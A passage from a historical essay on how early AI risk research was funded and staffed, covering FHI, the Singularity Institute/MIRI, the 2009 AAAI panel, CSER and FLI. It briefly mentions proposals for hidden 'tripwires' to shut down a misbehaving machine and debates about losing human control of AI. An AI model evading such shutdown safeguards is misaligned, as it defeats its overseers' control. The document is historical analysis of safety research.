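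FHI's budget for the year to November 2007 was £263,113, but a reader found that it had spent only £135,815, and wondered whether they had misread the tables. Another reader pointed out that the underspending seemed inconsistent with FHI's wish to hire more people. If the figures are right, FHI left about half its budget unspent when, by Sandberg's account, it was short of money. This may be because outside grants were paying some of the salaries.

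The Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute* gives 2012 as the end of the School's direct funding for the institute, but a later announcement, *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018), gives 2015. The School began a separate programme on the impacts of future technology in 2011, which may account for the difference.

### Who worked at FHI

Sandberg remembers three salaried researchers besides the director in the early years. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* lists four: Sandberg from January 2006, the philosopher Rebecca Roache from the same year, and Rafaela Hillerbrand and Nicholas Shackel from that December. Research associates, among them the economist Robin Hanson, received no salary from FHI, so counting the names on its website would exaggerate its size.

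The staff then shrank when Hillerbrand left in October 2008 and Roache later went on maternity leave. According to the institute's report, its research staff consisted of Bostrom and Sandberg for half of the period from 2008 to 2010.

Replacing people at FHI took time. *PostDoc with Nick Bostrom at Oxford* (2009), a September advertisement, offered a two-year fellowship at £28,839 to £38,757 a year. The next research fellow on Timelines Wiki's list, Eric Mandelbaum, joined in June 2010. More than 170 people had applied for his post, so FHI had no shortage of willing academics, but it is unclear how many of them wanted to work on AI. The 2009 advertisement asked for someone in "interdisciplinary science or philosophy", and Mandelbaum worked mainly on the philosophy of mind.

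### How restricted grants shaped the research

FHI's first major project was ENHANCE, a European Union project on the ethics and social effects of human enhancement that ran from 2006 to 2008. FHI and the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, an Oxford centre that shared its offices, studied cognitive enhancement, such as the use of drugs or devices to improve memory or concentration. Project funding of this kind is restricted, so the recipient has to spend it on what the funder has agreed to. Sandberg says that FHI produced the "deliverables" the grant required and used the project to protect some time for the questions the researchers cared about more.

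The restrictions also affected hiring and publication. Outside faculty members sat on the panels that appointed researchers, and candidates had to be able to produce work other academics would recognise. Staff felt strongly obliged to write papers that fitted existing disciplines. Between November 2005 and July 2007, FHI produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and five books, though Sandberg thinks a fair amount of this work served the grants more than the institute's own aims.

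In a comment that Sandberg quotes, Bostrom wrote that without enough private money "we have to chase academic funding pots", and that FHI then had to do some less relevant work. He worried that private donors would look at that work and conclude that FHI was not worth supporting. The comment was partly an appeal to donors, so Bostrom had a reason to stress the problem, but the list of FHI's outputs supports him. Sotala counted 59 citations to the 22 journal articles highlighted in FHI's report for 2008–2010, and 39 of those were to a single paper on cognitive enhancement. Two of the three events that FHI listed for the same period were also about cognitive enhancement.

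Grants only partly explain this emphasis on human enhancement. The Future of Humanity Institute's launch page, written before it had hired anyone, listed four research programmes. One was on global catastrophic risks, and two were on improving human capacities and the ethics of doing so. AI appeared only in the fourth, beside molecular manufacturing, as an example of a radical technology. Bostrom and Sandberg, both transhumanists, had been interested in enhancement for years. The European money probably made their work on it much larger than it would otherwise have been, but unrestricted money in 2006 seems unlikely to have produced an AI safety group.

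FHI also held a workshop in May 2007 on whole brain emulation, the idea of copying a mind by simulating its brain in detail on a computer, and published a technical roadmap the next year. From 17 to 20 July 2008 it held a conference on global catastrophic risks, with AI as one of several topics. Sandberg regards it as a milestone in creating an academic community around such risks. The conference website also advertised a book of essays edited by Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, which Oxford University Press published that September. Yudkowsky spoke at the conference and wrote chapters for the book.

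The Singularity Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had several connections. Bostrom sat on the Singularity Institute's advisory board. In November 2006 Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias with FHI's support, and Yudkowsky wrote there before founding LessWrong. This overlap let the two groups share ideas easily, but it also meant that the field had fewer independent thinkers than one might assume from their two staff lists.

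According to Sandberg, FHI's members had discussed existential risk from AI for many years, but it was not yet a core part of their academic research. That started to change in 2009, when Bostrom began a book on existential risk and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. The institute hired its first technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012.

### Money and staff up to 2009

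The table covers the years with a recorded sum for at least one of the organisations. The Singularity Institute's figures before 2008 are for single fundraising drives or groups of gifts, and its later figures are total revenue. FHI's figures are budgets for financial years that run from autumn to autumn.

| Year | Singularity Institute: money | Singularity Institute: staff | FHI: money | FHI: research staff |
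|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | $35,000 from one drive | Yudkowsky on research grants; executive director from March | – | – |
| 2006 | $200,000 from Thiel's matching challenge | Officers on salaries for the first time | £203,665 | Bostrom, Sandberg and Roache; two more from December |
| 2007 | $323,000 from three donors | Director of research from September | £263,113 | Bostrom and three or four others |
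| 2008 | $426,000 | Three salaried | – | One departure in October |
| 2009 | $628,000 | Three salaried | About £462,000 | At times only Bostrom and Sandberg |

Both organisations had a philanthropic backer, despite their small budgets. Thiel backed the Singularity Institute from the winter of 2005–2006, and Martin had funded FHI since it opened. Both men supported work that most foundations would have found too strange, but their gifts were modest by the standards of research funding. In 2009 the two organisations had about $1.3 million between them, half of what the National Science Foundation had offered each year for a single centre on nanotechnology and society. Much of that $1.3 million went on Summits, blogs, enhancement ethics and risks other than AI. After 2010, donors began to ask seriously whether either organisation could have made good use of a much larger gift.

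Neither organisation had a full-time AI safety research programme inside a computer science department. FHI belonged to a philosophy faculty, and the Singularity Institute was not part of a university. Its staff and fellows presented papers on machine ethics and the control of advanced AI in 2009, mainly at conferences on computing and philosophy. Goertzel organised conferences on artificial general intelligence in 2008 and 2009 that attracted people who wrote software, but these conferences were about how to build such systems.

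Some of the ideas were nevertheless starting to reach computer scientists. In December 2009 Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig published the third edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a standard university textbook, which mentioned Yudkowsky and Friendly AI for the first time. A student who wanted to write a doctorate on the subject would still have needed to find a willing supervisor in an ordinary department.

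## 2009: the AAAI panel and why it led to no programme

AAAI, the professional society for AI researchers, had the standing among computer scientists that the Singularity Institute lacked. In 2008 and 2009 it brought together 25 people, nearly all prominent AI researchers, to discuss the long-term effects of their work, including whether humans might lose control of intelligent machines. Most doubted this would happen. They recommended research on predicting how complex systems behave, but the recommendation led to no programme.

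### Members and meetings

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, commissioned the study as president of AAAI and co-chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's members had elected Horvitz to a two-year presidency that began in 2007. In The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), he said AAAI would have had to make some sort of statement eventually, because people worried about intelligent machines were becoming more vocal.

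Under its terms of reference, Horvitz and Selman's panel was to consider when machines might match or surpass human abilities, respond to concerns about loss of control, and ask whether research guidelines or constraints on autonomous systems would help. It was also to separate myth from reality in people's anxieties about AI, so public opinion was part of its subject from the start.

The panel included Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University and the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. Several panellists later won grants in the 2015 competition. Wallach and Allen, who had a book on artificial moral agents coming out that year, noted in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) that nobody from the machine ethics community took part. The Singularity Institute and FHI had no one on the panel either.

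The panel split into three subgroups. David McAllester, head of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, chaired the one on the pace of progress and the control of AI. David Waltz of Columbia University chaired another on ethics and law. Milind Tambe of the University of Southern California chaired the third, on the nature and timing of "potentially disruptive advances", but its subject had changed to shorter-term challenges by the time the chairs reported. This left the long-term dangers mainly to McAllester's group.

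Discussion by phone and email began in mid-2008. Nineteen of the 25 then met over the weekend of 21–22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. (The New York Times gave the date as 25 February, a Wednesday, which is probably a mistake.) Biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA, after halting some of their own experiments. Their meeting led to safety guidelines under which the research continued.

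Horvitz and Selman hoped to write a report as crisp and readable as the biologists', but they thought the two situations had little else in common. The biologists had faced an urgent problem during a moratorium, whereas AI researchers openly called their field's progress somewhat disappointing. Some panellists thought that part of the urgency in 2009 came from non-experts. The chairs gave as examples Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* and a forthcoming film of the same name.

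### The interim report

Horvitz and Selman published a short interim report in August 2009. McAllester's subgroup had reviewed earlier writing on an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves. The panel was sceptical of both this idea and large-scale loss of control. The subgroup wanted scientists to reassure the public about such outcomes, explain why they themselves felt comfortable, teach people about the benefits of AI and turn their attention to shorter-term problems.

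The interim report does not spell out the reasons for this comfort, but panellists gave some of them when they presented their conclusions that July. Campbell (2009) reported in the New Scientist article *Smart machines* that most members doubted an intelligence explosion would happen in the foreseeable future, because no existing project seemed likely to produce a system that could improve itself. Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University added that much AI research was aimed at narrow systems, such as programs good only at mathematics.

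These are reasons to think the danger was far off, but they have no bearing on whether people could control such a machine once somebody built it. The panellists all thought human-level AI was possible in principle, but their estimates of how many years away it was ranged from 20 to 1,000. Anyone who believed the lower figure had good reason to want the research to start soon.

McAllester was less comfortable than his subgroup's summary suggests. *The Singularity* (2009), a post by the theoretical computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, recounts a conversation in which McAllester said that the Singularity could happen within a couple of decades and would definitely happen eventually. He expected that people would first be able to converse easily with computers, and that later a computer would improve itself and the improved version would do the same. Fortnow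 disagreed and thought that human reasoning was beyond any machine.

Unlike Joy's essay, the panel recommended technical problems for computer scientists to work on, and some of this research would count as AI risk work. Its members felt that more work on "understanding and verifying the range of behaviors" of complex systems would be valuable, to reduce unexpected outcomes. In computer science, verifying a program means establishing, often by mathematical proof, that it will always stay within specified limits. Some panellists also wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion and a classification of its possible forms, so that researchers could estimate how likely and dangerous each one was.

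Most of the other recommendations were about nearer-term problems. Tambe's subgroup wanted research on protecting privacy, machines that can explain their reasoning, and smooth transfers of control between machines and people. It also warned that criminals or hostile governments might build malware that learns about its victims, and proposed working on defences before there was any evidence of such attacks. Waltz's subgroup considered who would be liable when an autonomous system did costly and unforeseen damage, and what might happen if machines expressed feelings they did not have.

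Selman later said that the panellists generally favoured careful study but saw "no high urgency for immediate action". They felt that the warnings, which had come from outside the field, were too alarmist. Hibbard (2010), in *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices*, counted the panel among the experts trying to soothe the public. He expected machines much more intelligent than humans within the lifetimes of children already born, and wanted a public debate about them. He largely accepted the panel's view that people would stay in control, but he worried that the owners of intelligent machines might, for example, use them to put people out of work or support dictators with robot armies.

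A donor or student who trusted the panel would have concluded that loss of control was a remote possibility and that AI researchers had already considered it. Because the panel mostly reassured people, 2009 is a weak example of an ignored warning. The panel's call for verification research is a better candidate for something people ignored.

### A front-page story about a sceptical panel

The panel first presented its findings at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Pasadena. According to IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), the one-hour session took place on the afternoon of 15 July, with Horvitz and Selman moderating and six other members speaking. Dietterich suggested the Singularity might not be the biggest worry. The speakers were more concerned about a virus that could study a smartphone's messages and diary and then impersonate its owner.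 Mitchell thought if researchers could write such a program, organised criminals could too.

Ten days later John Markoff, who had also covered Joy's essay, wrote about the panel in the New York Times. His article made the front page on Sunday 26 July. It opened with computer scientists debating whether to limit research that might lead to loss of human control, but further down it reported that they generally discounted the idea of highly centralised superintelligences. Horvitz told Markoff that some research might take place in a high-security laboratory. The interim report, published the following month, contains neither that proposal nor a call for limits on research.

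The article reached many people. Strudelkugel's summary on the technology site Slashdot, *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*, drew 652 comments. Fortnow, who knew several of the panellists, thought the article read a bit like bad science fiction. It gave alarmed readers little to act on. The only new organisation Markoff mentioned was Singularity University, which had begun offering courses that summer to prepare people for rapid technological change. He did not mention the Singularity Institute or the Future of Humanity Institute.

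Paul Berg, the Nobel laureate who organised the biologists' 1975 meeting, told Markoff that scientists should talk to the public before opinions harden, as they had over genetically modified food. Mitchell said he had gone to Asilomar thinking Joy and Kurzweil were far off in their predictions, and that the meeting had made him want to be more outspoken. But the issue he singled out was the vast amount of data that companies and others collect about people's lives.

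### No final report and no budget

Markoff expected a full report by the end of 2009, but it almost certainly never appeared. In 2012 the essay collection *Singularity Hypotheses* reprinted Horvitz and Selman's interim report, still with the statement that the final one had not come out. AAAI's page about the panel now has only that document and the slides from Pasadena.

The reprint came with two replies. The AI researcher Itamar Arel thought the panel's caution reflected the field's disappointment at the lack of a breakthrough, and warned that one could still come fairly soon. He wanted researchers to assume that human-level AI was plausible and ask how long people could control it. Vernor Vinge, the computer scientist and novelist who had popularised the Singularity, was more relaxed. He agreed with the panel that better collaboration between people and machines was valuable, and expected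 more people to join the effort over time, mostly for happy reasons.

A later AAAI presidential panel did finish a report of this kind. AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025) describes a panel of 24 researchers that started in the summer of 2024 and published a full report on 17 topics the next spring. In 2009 the change of president may have mattered, because Martha Pollack had succeeded Horvitz by December and his panel had no permanent committee or office to continue the work.

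Horvitz and Selman did not name a sponsor, a budget or any staff. The obvious expense was a weekend's travel and accommodation for 19 people, and AAAI most likely paid for this, since it had commissioned the study. AAAI's office could not have done much more, because none of the staff it listed in 2009 had research jobs. They were an executive director, an accountant who also managed the office, two conference coordinators and a membership coordinator.

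The society was also short of money. Minutes of a council meeting on 8 December 2009, printed in AAAI's magazine, record an operating deficit, substantial cuts the year before and a fall in membership. The council planned to draw 3–5 percent from its investments in 2010. At the same meeting it discussed reviving AI Topics, a website that explained AI to students, journalists and the public. Sheila McIlraith, who had been at Asilomar, and a colleague argued that AAAI had a responsibility to communicate with the public and to present AI thoughtfully. This resembled the panel's proposal for outreach, though the minutes do not connect the two. In January the council approved a one-time payment of $10,000, on condition that the website support itself afterwards.

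The council also discussed how AAAI might use money that the journal *Artificial Intelligence* was offering for projects with a broad impact. Members suggested paying for speakers from countries where AI research was just emerging, distributing a poster and developing robotics materials for schools, and they agreed that AI Topics was the best fit. Horvitz and McIlraith were both on the call, but the minutes do not mention the panel or any suggestion of spending the money on its work.

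### Who could have paid for the research

NSF was the most natural source of money for university researchers. Haym Hirsh, who ran its division for information and intelligent systems, sat on AAAI's council and took part in the December call, so the society had a direct contact in the relevant part of NSF. Because NSF mostly funds proposals that researchers send in, panellists at American universities could have applied for grants on verification without waiting for a new programme.

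The AAAI panel spoke of investing in several kinds of research, but did not propose a sum or say which agency should pay. Creating a dedicated programme, like the one Congress had ordered for nanotechnology, would have taken more work.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had an obvious interest in whether autonomous vehicles and weapons would stay within their limits. Its programme managers choose the topics they fund, so someone would have had to persuade one of them to fund this one. AAAI was only starting to organise itself to approach government agencies. Ron Brachman, a former president of the society, had recently agreed to lead a committee on whether AAAI should have a government liaison, and he was still asking the council which agencies and people in Washington to approach.

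Horvitz worked in a company laboratory, which could have paid for the work from its own budget. But in his 2014 account of what followed from the panel, he mentioned no grant or research programme from Microsoft, NSF, DARPA or anyone else. He wrote that the panel had reviewed existing methods that amounted to more formal versions of Asimov's laws, and that much remained to be done with theorem proving, decision theory and program verification. Some ordinary software verification grants in those years may well have supported relevant work without referring to the panel, and they would be hard to identify now.

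People with the right skills were available. AAAI's 2010 conference had 13 workshops, including one on intelligent security and one on AI and model checking, a technique for testing every state a system can reach against a specification. None of the workshops was about the long-term effects of AI, but a grant competition might have drawn on their participants, whom AAAI already had a way to reach.

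The institutional explanation would be stronger if some of these researchers had tried to follow up the panel's recommendations and failed to find money. None of the panellists quoted by Markoff and Campbell complained about a shortage of grants. The panel was so unworried that few of the panellists' colleagues had a reason to change topics, and a new fund in 2009 might have attracted few applicants. Horvitz came to want a longer-lasting study, but did not approach Stanford University about hosting one until early 2014.

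## 2010–2013: new donors, effective altruism and a Cambridge centre

No programme followed the AAAI panel, but the two small organisations outside mainstream AI research kept growing. Between 2010 and 2013, both made AI risk research their main work, or nearly so, and a third centre started at Cambridge. A few people with access to large fortunes also began to ask whether AI risk work was a good use of money, but very little of their money had reached the field by the end of 2013.

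### No immediate plans for more money

GiveWell, which looked for charities with strong evidence of results, kept receiving questions about the Singularity Institute. Karnofsky answered in a blog post, GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010). He thought AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion, but he did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors. In February 2011 he interviewed Jasen Murray, who ran the institute's visiting fellows programme, and some colleagues, and asked whether the institute could do substantially more with substantially more funding.

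They told Karnofsky that they spent about $500,000 a year. Four full-time employees earned $226,000 between them, and the fellows programme cost roughly $15,000 a month. They had no immediate plans for more funding. A slight surplus was useful in case a conference or a promising recruit came along, and they were thinking about better living and working space. Michael Vassar, the president, did want money for a new project, a panel of experts who would make sense of confusing research on subjects such as nutrition. A project to build a Friendly AI might cost several million dollars a year, once the institute had the theoretical groundwork and the right team.

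A donor offering $5 million in 2011 would therefore have found an organisation that agreed with them about the danger but had no use for most of the money. The interview notes are rough, and in January 2012 Karnofsky commented under his old GiveWell post that the institute's representatives had since implied they could use more money, but had shown no interest in explaining how.

### Jaan Tallinn

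The staff named Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the internet telephone company Skype, as two impressive supporters. They said Tallinn had spent several days around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas, found none, and become a donor. He already had some familiarity with such subjects. The Lifeboat Foundation lists him as one of its own ten largest donors since 2007, and as one of the Singularity Institute's since 2010.

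Tallinn's first large commitment was a matching offer. From 21 December 2010 to 20 January 2011, he and another donor, Edwin Evans, matched gifts to the institute up to $125,000, according to Timelines Wiki. He gave another $100,000 in the fundraising year that began in March 2013. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists his total as $1,631,447, but that figure covers all his years as a donor and includes money his matching offers drew from other people.

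Karnofsky telephoned Tallinn in May 2011, and they published an edited version of the call and the emails that followed (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Tallinn said that the institute had first brought the problem to his attention, and that he valued this far above its research, which he knew only slightly. He put the chance of dying in an AI disaster in double digits. He compared the situation to having a terminal illness, where looking for a cure is better than doing nothing, even if the moment is a poor one. He wanted the institute to build practical safeguards, such as hidden "tripwires" that would shut down a misbehaving machine, and to think about how it would scale up the search for answers if it had more money. But he agreed that it seemed to have enough money for its work at the time. He knew of only two to five research groups of this kind, depending on how one counted.

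Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined the call and was unconvinced. Tallinn had compared the work to defusing a bomb. Amodei answered that nobody knew what the bomb looked like or whether there was one, and that trying to defuse it might set it off. Five years later he was one of the technical advisers who helped Open Philanthropy assess the institute's research.

### Karnofsky's critique

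In May 2012 Karnofsky published a long post on LessWrong explaining why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute. He had three objections to its ideas.

The institute hoped to work out in advance, in formal terms, what goals would make an extremely powerful machine safe. Karnofsky thought that switching on such a machine would very probably end in disaster even if 100 brilliant experts had checked the argument for its safety, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them on a small scale first. He also thought that the institute had overlooked a safer design, in which a very intelligent program would be a "tool" that reports its conclusions and takes no action, just as Google Maps displays the best route and the driver decides whether to follow it. He added that nobody knew what advanced AI would look like, so a theory written in 2012 would most likely turn out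 to be irrelevant. He had told Tallinn the year before that such work was a bit like trying to design Facebook before the internet was in use.

Karnofsky was blunter about the organisation itself. He said it had few impressive endorsements, published little for its size, and spent much of its time on blogging and "rationality training". Its staff seemed to him to believe they reasoned better than other people, without the achievements to prove it. He was also troubled by the 2009 theft. He concluded that withholding money would probably do more for the institute's own mission than donating.

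Karnofsky still thought that reducing the risk of human extinction was a promising cause. He suggested that donors committed to it pay into a donor-advised fund, a charitable account whose holder recommends grants later. They could put "existential risk" in the fund's name and wait for better recipients. His advice is the best evidence from before 2014 that money for the field lacked suitable recipients. It only partly supports the institutional explanation, because if the research was premature, as he believed, even a well-run institute with twice the staff would have been a poor recipient.

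### The institute's answers

Luke Muehlhauser, who had become executive director in November 2011, read the critique in draft and accepted much of it, especially the part about past competence. He and Yudkowsky did not accept its argument about tools. Yudkowsky argued in the comments that getting the mathematics right for a safe tool is not much easier than for a safe agent, even if it sounds easier in English. Muehlhauser added that people would have strong incentives to build machines that act on their own, whatever the first careful teams did.

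Muehlhauser also explained why the institute had done so little research. A serious team would need at least a few million dollars a year and a supply of able mathematicians who cared about the problem, and until very recently the institute had had neither. Blogs and conferences were its way of getting both. Despite an apparent conflict, this is compatible with the staff's statement in 2011 that they had no use for much more money, because the institute could not have used the money without recruits, whom it also needed money to employ.

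In the comments on the critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, one of the institute's own people claimed that recent reforms could not have happened without higher funding. Muehlhauser disagreed, because many of the reforms had cost very little. He had no management experience when he took over, and had mostly read what experts advised and telephoned people who had solved the same problem. Several of the institute's official advisers told him that nobody there had ever asked them for advice. Yudkowsky replied that he had known he could not run the organisation, and that the people he hoped would run it had not managed to either. By his account, donations in the 2000s kept the institute going through several years of poor management until it found Muehlhauser, who could run it.

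### A new name and a research programme

On 6 December 2012 Singularity University (2012) announced that it had bought the Singularity Summit. Neither side published the price. According to the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), most of the proceeds went into a separate fund for a Friendly AI research team. The rationality training moved to a new charity, the Center for Applied Rationality. Muehlhauser told supporters that after 12 years spent largely on building a movement, the institute had enough supporters to find qualified researchers, if it could afford to hire them.

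The buyer also wanted to end the confusion between two organisations with "Singularity" in their names. MIRI (2013) announced its new name on 30 January. Some of the researchers it had consulted said they might feel awkward working somewhere whose name sounded narrow or "partisan", so it chose a name as bland as that of most university laboratories.

Mundane administrative problems had taken up a great deal of time. In MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2013), Muehlhauser recalled that in mid-2012 a simple task might require four documents that did not exist, figures that staff could not get from the payroll system, and an estimate of costs that nobody had tracked. During 2013 the staff replaced the payroll system, built a reliable donor database and moved to a larger office near the Berkeley campus. They also won an exemption from the annual cap on H-1B visas, which made it easier to hire foreigners.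 More than 450 people had signed up as volunteers, but together they contributed only about 25 hours a month.

The research began with workshops. Four people, among them Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, spent a week on a single mathematical problem in November 2012 and came away with a result that they thought worth one to three papers. MIRI held five more workshops in 2013, attended by 35 researchers. A separate instalment of MIRI's *2013 in Review* gives an unusually clear view of how interest turned into staff:

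| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Genuine applications to attend, June to December 2013 | 227 |
| Applicants judged promising so far | 60 |
| Of these, attended a workshop in 2013 | 23 |
| Workshop participants whom MIRI expected to hire in early 2014 | 2 |

About half of the 23 had had little or no earlier contact with MIRI, so the workshops reached new people, but few of the participants were established researchers. Almost all were under 30, and only three of the 35 held a university post of assistant professor or above. Senior researchers often complained to Muehlhauser that the institute's work was not formal enough or took too much effort to understand. But he noticed that earlier academic work existed on every open problem Yudkowsky had described, and concluded that ordinary mathematicians and computer scientists could work on many of them without using the phrase "Friendly AI".

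At the end of 2013 MIRI had five full-time staff, of whom only Yudkowsky was a researcher. Muehlhauser defended the ratio by saying that good administrators were easier to find than good researchers and could handle paperwork for them. He estimated that MIRI published about as much Friendly AI research that year as in the previous 12 years combined.

### MIRI's donors in 2013

Muehlhauser reported in the fundraising instalment of MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) that MIRI raised about $1.66 million in the year from March 2013. The largest gift was $525,000 in the cryptocurrency XRP from the programmer Jed McCaleb. Thiel gave $250,000 and Tallinn gave $100,000, so these three donors supplied more than half of the total. Foundations and public agencies gave nothing. In October 2013, Muehlhauser said in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) that staff were trying grant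 writing to see if it worked.

MIRI asked nearly everyone who had given more than $3,000 how they first heard of it. Of about 35 who replied, 21 named Yudkowsky's blog posts and another four named his *Harry Potter* fan fiction. The survey covered only existing donors, so it cannot show whom other kinds of publicity might have reached. Still, it suggests that MIRI's money came from an audience it had spent years building, and that hardly any came from the newspaper readers alarmed in 2009. MIRI found it very difficult to win donors who had not already spent time among effective altruists or people interested in rationality or existential risk. It decided to direct new contacts to those communities before asking them for money.

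By April 2014 the answer to Karnofsky's question of 2011 had changed. MIRI had three full-time researchers and other candidates it said it would hire if it had the money, and it wanted to raise $1.7 million by the following March. Muehlhauser wrote that MIRI could spend much more money on its most valuable work than it could a year before. Any fundraising appeal would say something similar, but MIRI backed this one with names, workshops and a waiting list, none of which the staff could have offered three years earlier. Donations then fell short. MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) records $1,237,557 in contributions for 2014, along with two new research fellows. Shortly before the Puerto Rico conference, MIRI could therefore probably have used a few hundred thousand dollars more each year, but it was far from being able to use $10 million.

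### FHI turns to AI

FHI came to AI risk through Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Sandberg dates the turn to January 2011, when the institute held its first AI conference and circulated an early manuscript of the book. Demis Hassabis spoke there for DeepMind, the London company he had just co-founded. Moshe Looks, whom Tallinn described as Google's lead developer of general AI, also spoke. According to Tallinn, Looks told other developers that they should listen to Yudkowsky, even if it was annoying to admit he was right.

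The James Martin School gave FHI a second grant of £1.2 million for 2012 to 2014. Spread evenly, that is £400,000 a year, nearly the institute's entire budget in 2008–2009. Even with this grant and its place at Oxford, FHI had only two technical specialists. Daniel Dewey, one of its first technical hires, had been a research associate of the Singularity Institute and had written a paper on machines that learn what to value, so FHI was drawing on researchers whom the poorer Singularity Institute had helped to develop.

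FHI was better than MIRI at attracting senior academics. In December 2012 it hosted an international conference on artificial general intelligence, along with a meeting on the technology's impacts. In September 2013 it hosted a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, where Stuart Russell gave the keynote, four years after his textbook first mentioned Friendly AI. Sandberg gives much of the credit for these events to the philosopher Vincent Müller, who joined FHI because of the School's programme on the impacts of future technology.

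### The Cambridge centre

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) started in 2012 as the Cambridge Project for Existential Risk. Its founders were Tallinn, the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society. No earlier organisation in the field had a leader of Rees's scientific standing. The press noticed immediately, and in November 2012 the technology site CNET ran the headline "Killer robots? Cambridge brains to assess AI risk".

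CSER added almost no staff to the field before the Puerto Rico conference. Price and Rees had other jobs, the project ran on seed money, and its first postdoctoral researchers arrived only in 2015, after it had won research grants. But it did give AI risk a respectable base at a second great university, and it involved Tallinn, until then mainly a donor, in setting up institutions. He helped found another, FLI, in 2014.

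CSER's capacity is hard to separate from the attention it received. Its founders' reputations attracted media coverage well before the centre produced research, and that coverage probably helped its grant applications.

### Effective altruism and the Good Ventures fortune

Effective altruism developed in these years around a few charities in Oxford and GiveWell in the United States. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can in 2009. Its members pledged at least a tenth of their income to effective charities, which at first meant charities fighting poverty. In 2011 MacAskill and Benjamin Todd started 80,000 Hours to advise people on careers that do the most good, and the Centre for Effective Altruism was set up to administer both organisations. Ord was also a regular at FHI, where people discussed human extinction more often than global poverty.

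These organisations brought little money to AI risk before 2015. They contributed a growing number of young people who were used to comparing causes and did not dismiss one for sounding odd. MIRI's decision to refer prospective donors to the organisations suggests that it already saw the value of such people.

GiveWell's contribution was potentially far larger. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna had set up the foundation Good Ventures to give away most of their multibillion-dollar fortune, and in 2012 they began working closely with GiveWell. The more adventurous part of the partnership was GiveWell Labs, which would consider any cause. In its review of 2013, GiveWell (2014) planned small steps towards separating Labs from its other work, including giving Labs a new name. Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project in summer 2014.

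Good Ventures' early grants went mainly to global health, and the partnership made no large grant for AI risk until it contributed to FLI's competition in 2015. *Conversation on existential risk* (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014) records a discussion in January 2014 in which the three were still trying to establish Karnofsky's views. He said that he was interested in global catastrophic risks generally, and rejected a sharp line between those and threats of extinction. Karnofsky (2016) recalled that for some time he had thought his main disagreement with MIRI's supporters was about "Pascal's Mugging", the problem of whether a tiny chance of an enormous benefit should outweigh everything else. He had thought many of them were relying on the argument that it should.

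Karnofsky's long argument with MIRI nevertheless influenced Open Philanthropy, which has written that its informal conversations with the institute over the years contributed to its decision to investigate AI risk and eventually to make it a focus area. The institutional explanation predicts this kind of traceable influence, and the account comes from a funder with no reason to flatter MIRI. Some people from the early debates were also involved in Open Philanthropy's later evaluation of MIRI. Nick Beckstead, who had argued with Karnofsky about existential risk under the 2010 blog post, led the investigation in 2016. Dewey, by then a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda, and Christiano was among the technical advisers.

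Open Philanthropy was not convinced by MIRI's research, and compared the papers it had reviewed to one to three years' output from an intelligent graduate student working without supervision. It also believed that MIRI's undiplomatic manner had made some mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of AI risk, which may have offset part of what the institute added to the field's capacity. Open Philanthropy decided against giving $1.5 million a year, which would have paid for four to six more researchers, and gave $500,000. Its reasons for making the grant included MIRI's early work in describing the problem and the fact that MIRI was "shovel-ready", with staff already in place and room for more funding.

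## 2014 to January 2015: a new institute, a conference and a $10 million donation

In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, its largest European acquisition up to then. DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis had spoken at FHI's first AI conference three years earlier. In January 2015 Musk promised $10 million for AI risk work to an institute founded after the sale. The order of events in between helps show which organisations were ready before there was public attention and which helped create it.

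### A volunteer institute in Boston

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a popular book on cosmology at the start of 2014. He and Meia Chita-Tegmark visited the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) during the book tour, and he asked how he could help. By May they had founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) with Jaan Tallinn, the physicist Anthony Aguirre and Viktoriya Krakovna, a doctoral student in statistics at Harvard. Tallinn and another donor, Matt Wage, provided the first funding.

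FLI officially launched with a panel discussion at MIT on 24 May. Tegmark (2014), in *FLI launch event @ MIT*, lists the actor Alan Alda as moderator and five speakers, two of them geneticists. AI was only part of the programme, with Tallinn covering its long-term future. FLI described itself as a sister organisation to MIRI, FHI and CSER that would concentrate on outreach. MIRI's plan for mid-2014 left outreach to FHI, CSER and FLI. One of FLI's first ideas, listed that May, was to bring AI researchers together to develop safety guidelines and make the subject more mainstream. This idea predates Bostrom's book and Musk's public warnings, so the Puerto Rico conference was not simply a reaction to them.

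FLI took in $201,329 in 2014, spent $22,410 and paid no salaries, according to its tax filings in ProPublica's Nonprofit Explorer. By these measures it was much smaller than the Singularity Institute had been in 2009.

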